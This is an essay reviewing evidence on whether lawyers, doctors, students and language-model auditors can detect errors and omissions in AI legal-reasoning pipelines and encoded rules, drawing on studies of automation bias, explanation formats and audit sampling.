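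Different readings of an electoral law can also produce different results. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) argues that the text of the Italian electoral law does not determine which calculation converts votes into seats. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, rival readings elect different deputies from the 2022 votes, and one reproduces the official result. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* also recounts a case from New South Wales, where the law did not make clear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates were elected at once. The official specification contradicted itself, and the certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a real council election. This happened even though the software applied its rule consistently and the law was almost entirely arithmetic.

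### Reading and correcting the encoded rule

Defenders of encoded rules can reply that people found these problems because someone had written the rule down precisely. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* traces this argument to Sergot and colleagues, who turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program and found that the translation exposed imprecision. A lawyer who reads the hearsay formula can see that it lacks an exclusion for opposing parties. If a model answers the question directly, she cannot tell whether it accounted for the exclusion or will do so next time. Once a developer corrects the formula, the correction applies to every later case.

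Developers can make this kind of reading easier. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, recommends interleaving a program with the text of the statute, so that later readers can compare each line of code with the words it translates. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for translating statutes into code. In a small study, French lawyers took a two-hour course and then read a piece of US tax law written in the language. Seven lawyers said they could certify the code, but only two of them found an error that the researchers had planted in it. The researchers call this result very encouraging and suggest that unfamiliarity with US tax law held the lawyers back, but for anyone relying on such a review, it matters more that five missed the error.

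People who wrote the code may be no better at noticing its errors. In the bankruptcy study, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their program to decide cases, although almost all the programs were wrong; none of the six law students were willing. Correcting a rule also takes work. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, build on rule-based legal systems but concede that these systems struggle with exceptions and ambiguities, which are hard to encode in a form that is easy to update. To apply the exclusion to Martin, a hearsay pipeline would need to read the complaint as well as the evidence.

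A solver can help people find the interpretations they need to settle. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites work by Vernie and Grabmair (2026), who used one to find inputs for which language models' encodings of the same EU provisions give different answers. If one hearsay encoding included the exclusion and another did not, the solver would produce a case such as James offering Martin's nod as evidence against Martin. A lawyer could decide that case without reading either formula. But the method works only if the encodings disagree. Both of Sadowski and Chudziak's hearsay formulas omit the exclusion, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

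## Can a reviewer find the error by reading the record?

No published study appears to have put errors into a legal pipeline's record and asked lawyers, judges or benefits officers to find them. The closest legal test is the small trial of the Catala language, in which two of seven lawyers found an error planted in an encoded tax rule rather than in the record of a case. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which doctors, students and paid online participants judged a machine's answer, with or without seeing its reasons.

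### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which the people who oversee high-risk systems should "remain aware" of this tendency.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

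People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the other (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the three altered ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model at all.

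Neither experiment isolates the effect of explanations, which might give a reader something to check or might just make wrong advice more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations are useful only when they let people verify the answer. By that standard, a reference to the page that describes where Martin was standing is a useful explanation of "made out of court". An argument about why a party is offering his nod is less useful, because a reader can't settle that question by checking a page.

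A trial with practising doctors at first looks more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group was more accurate than the unaided group by 12.2 percentage points, and more accurate than the group given little or no explanation by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

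Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong advice do not support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who read a chain of thought followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for those who saw only the diagnosis (a figure implied by the published rates and group sizes). GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, the chain of thought made no significant difference, although this excluded cases where the AI's help mattered more. Much of the gain from the chain of thought could come from better advice and from radiologists' greater willingness to accept correct advice.

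Palod and colleagues studied people who could not solve the problems themselves. The participants, 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25, judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table's rates for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's published accuracy and recall.

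| What participants saw | Accepted when the answer was right | Accepted when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh on the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. Among accepted answers, the share that were wrong was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even a ten-point difference could be due to chance. People who saw the full reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

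People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which suggests that a pipeline could print the best objection to each finding beside the model's reason for it. Listing alternatives without arguments may make people more likely to accept errors. In the radiology trial, doctors who received five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, far more than any other group.

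Research on judges has mostly concerned risk scores. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites one study in which judges followed a pretrial risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which they often overrode the algorithm. In a sample of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they picked out relevant information that it lacked. A risk score gives a judge no findings to check, so these rates do not show whether a judge would catch a wrong predicate.

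### Planted errors in written steps

Three experiments come closer to an audit because the researchers put known errors into stepwise reasoning. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, left the steps intact and made only the final yes or no wrong. Their 24 participants, who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration, judged 15 outputs on critical-thinking exercises, seven of them faulty. They had an estimated 71% to 81% chance of judging correctly when the output was right and a 25% to 54% chance when it was wrong.

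The paper suggests that readers caught errors most often in medium-length outputs. But there were only seven faulty outputs across the three lengths, so the particular questions, rather than length, could explain the difference. The low overall detection rate matters more here. Many professionals missed a conclusion that did not follow from the steps above it, an error that a solver rules out.

Zhou and colleagues showed 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which had an error planted in one step, and asked them to name the faulty step. Students who read ordinary text named it in 66.1% of cases, compared with 79.3% to 85.2% for students who saw the steps as highlighted blocks, lines of pseudo-code or a diagram.

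This supports developers who want a structured record, but the structured versions also had coloured variables and a summary of the problem, which may have helped as much as the layout. The students could have done the arithmetic themselves. Little can be learned from their scores for spotting that a solution was wrong (73.5% to 85.6%), because anyone who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%.

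Omissions are harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction, invented a detail or left it unchanged.

| Change to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
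|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The readers could see both the picture and the text, and the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Most still missed the omissions, which were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models. Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about two-fifths. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to find fewer errors, so a reviewer who expects "hearsay" may be less critical of a record that reaches that conclusion.

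### One file, several errors

The tenant's lawsuit over the fire can show which errors are visible in the pipeline's record. Suppose a neighbour's witness statement reads: "On Monday the postman told me the alarm was dead. On Tuesday the landlord told me the same." The tenant offers both remarks to prove that the alarm was not working. One reviewer has only the pipeline's record, and another also has the witness statement.

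| Error | Reviewer with the record only | Reviewer with the record and the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks the postman's remark as made in court "because the neighbour will repeat it at trial" | Can see it | Can see it |
| The model marks it as made in court "because the postman was testifying" | Cannot see it | Can see it by checking the passage |
| The model never lists the landlord's remark | Cannot see it | Can see it by reading the whole statement |
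| The encoded rule lacks the exclusion for an opposing party's own words | Can see it only if she knows the exclusion | Can see it only if she knows the exclusion |

A reviewer can spot a bad reason for a finding by reading the record. For example, a hearsay finding might rely on where the neighbour will repeat the postman's words, when the rule depends on where the postman spoke. But if the model invents a fact that fits the finding, the record is consistent and the reviewer can't find the error from the record alone. Lee's system for Korean prosecutors would help reviewers catch invented facts, because it links each finding to a passage in the file.

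Links do not help a reviewer find the landlord's missing remark, because the record has no findings about it. A reviewer who follows the links will reach the sentence about Monday and may never read the one about Tuesday. To find the omission, she has to start from the witness statement, list the remarks herself and compare her list with the model's.

The missing exclusion makes the answer about the landlord's remark wrong even if every finding is right. A lawyer may notice the omission, but a benefits officer or a clerk who learned the rule from the software probably won't.

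### Language models as auditors

An agency with thousands of records may want another model to read them. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three models, all now superseded, audit mathematical reasoning. They took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step and had a model rewrite one step in each so that it looked plausible but no longer followed logically. Each of the three models then read the whole solution and either named the faulty step or reported that it found none.

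| Auditor | Reported an error in altered solutions | Named the right step | Reported an error in sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms would matter most in practice. If 100 of an agency's 1,000 records contained an error and o4-mini performed as it did here, it would flag 94 of the faulty records and about 364 of the sound ones. Roughly four out of five warnings would be false. It would name the wrong step or none for 32 of the 100 faulty records.

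False alarms were rarer when the auditor saw only the steps up to a given point and judged the last one. In that test, o4-mini caught 92.0% of altered steps and rejected 10.4% of sound ones. But a hearsay record has five findings, and if o4-mini wrongly rejected each at that rate, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 42% of sound records.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the auditors to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps deleted, the average scores were still between 2.91 and 3.29, against a reference score of 2.17. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, so the exact amount of overrating depends on that model's scoring. But the auditors' rankings of the solutions by completeness also matched the reference only weakly. They seem to have treated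 smooth text as complete, much as human readers did with the moral judgements.

An auditor might do better with the source to compare against, but access alone may not be enough. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025), models had trouble finding a student's first mistake even when given the correct answer.

In Mittal and Arike, the altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed, probably because a symbol gives the auditor something definite to compare with earlier steps. This suggests that errors are easier to find in formal records. A hearsay formula is a formal record, but the model's explanation of why a party is offering a statement is ordinary prose. The results come from a single prompt for each task, and nobody has shown that they carry over to law.

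### The cost of a complete check

Catching omissions is slow because the reviewer has to read the file as well as the record. Suppose a file takes 80 minutes to read, and a lawyer who has read it needs another ten to decide whether a remark is hearsay. The record has five findings, and she can check the passage linked to each in two minutes. Checking all five takes ten minutes, while deciding the case afresh takes 90. But if she also reads the file for remarks that the model left out, the audit takes 90 minutes too.

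Checking the record saves a reviewer more time when the rule is laborious to apply. In a tax case, she can leave the arithmetic to the solver once she has confirmed the facts. For short problems such as the LegalBench items, reading five explanations probably takes longer than answering the question.

Many of the errors a thorough reviewer finds in free-form reasoning do not affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how the steps in models' reasoning depend on one another and found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. With a solver, the reviewer can start with the findings that could change the conclusion.

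Reviewers may also check less carefully where checking is hardest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce this deference. In a hearsay record, reviewers would then defer most on the purpose predicate, which is the finding that most needs a second opinion.

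### Sampling, searches and consistency checks

Defenders of pipelines can reply that an agency need not audit every record in full. It could draw 300 files at random and have lawyers make the findings from the source without seeing the model's answers, which would also prevent automation bias from affecting the comparison. Because every record has the same fields, the agency could count errors for each predicate and learn, for example, that the model is reliable at identifying where people spoke but unreliable at identifying purpose. If the lawyers found no missing statements in any of the 300 files, the share of all files with missing statements would probably be below 1%, since at a rate of 1% there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

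An agency could also sample free-form explanations, but someone would first have to identify the findings in each one, and some explanations would omit a condition.

Searching across cases can expose errors that look sensible individually, and Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 system already allows this. If the model often marks a remark as made in court because a witness will repeat it there, an auditor who lists those findings beside their source passages would soon see the pattern. Simple programs could also flag a statement marked as both in court and out of court, or a file in which phrases such as "told me" outnumber the statements in the record. The second program would catch the landlord's missing remark because it searches the source text, but it would also flag many harmless files.

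These methods work best on errors that recur. A low error rate across 300 files does not help the tenant if hers is the file with the missing remark, and searching the findings cannot reveal an exclusion if the record has no field for it.

No study appears to have compared such audits with audits of prose. A fair trial would give lawyers mostly correct records, which the mathematics experiment did not do, because a long run of correct findings may lead reviewers to stop checking. It could also use a measure from *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), in which participants mark the step they think is faulty and researchers record how often that feedback leads the model to a correct answer. In a pipeline that ends with a solver, this measure would show how often a lawyer's correction turned a wrong legal conclusion into the right one.
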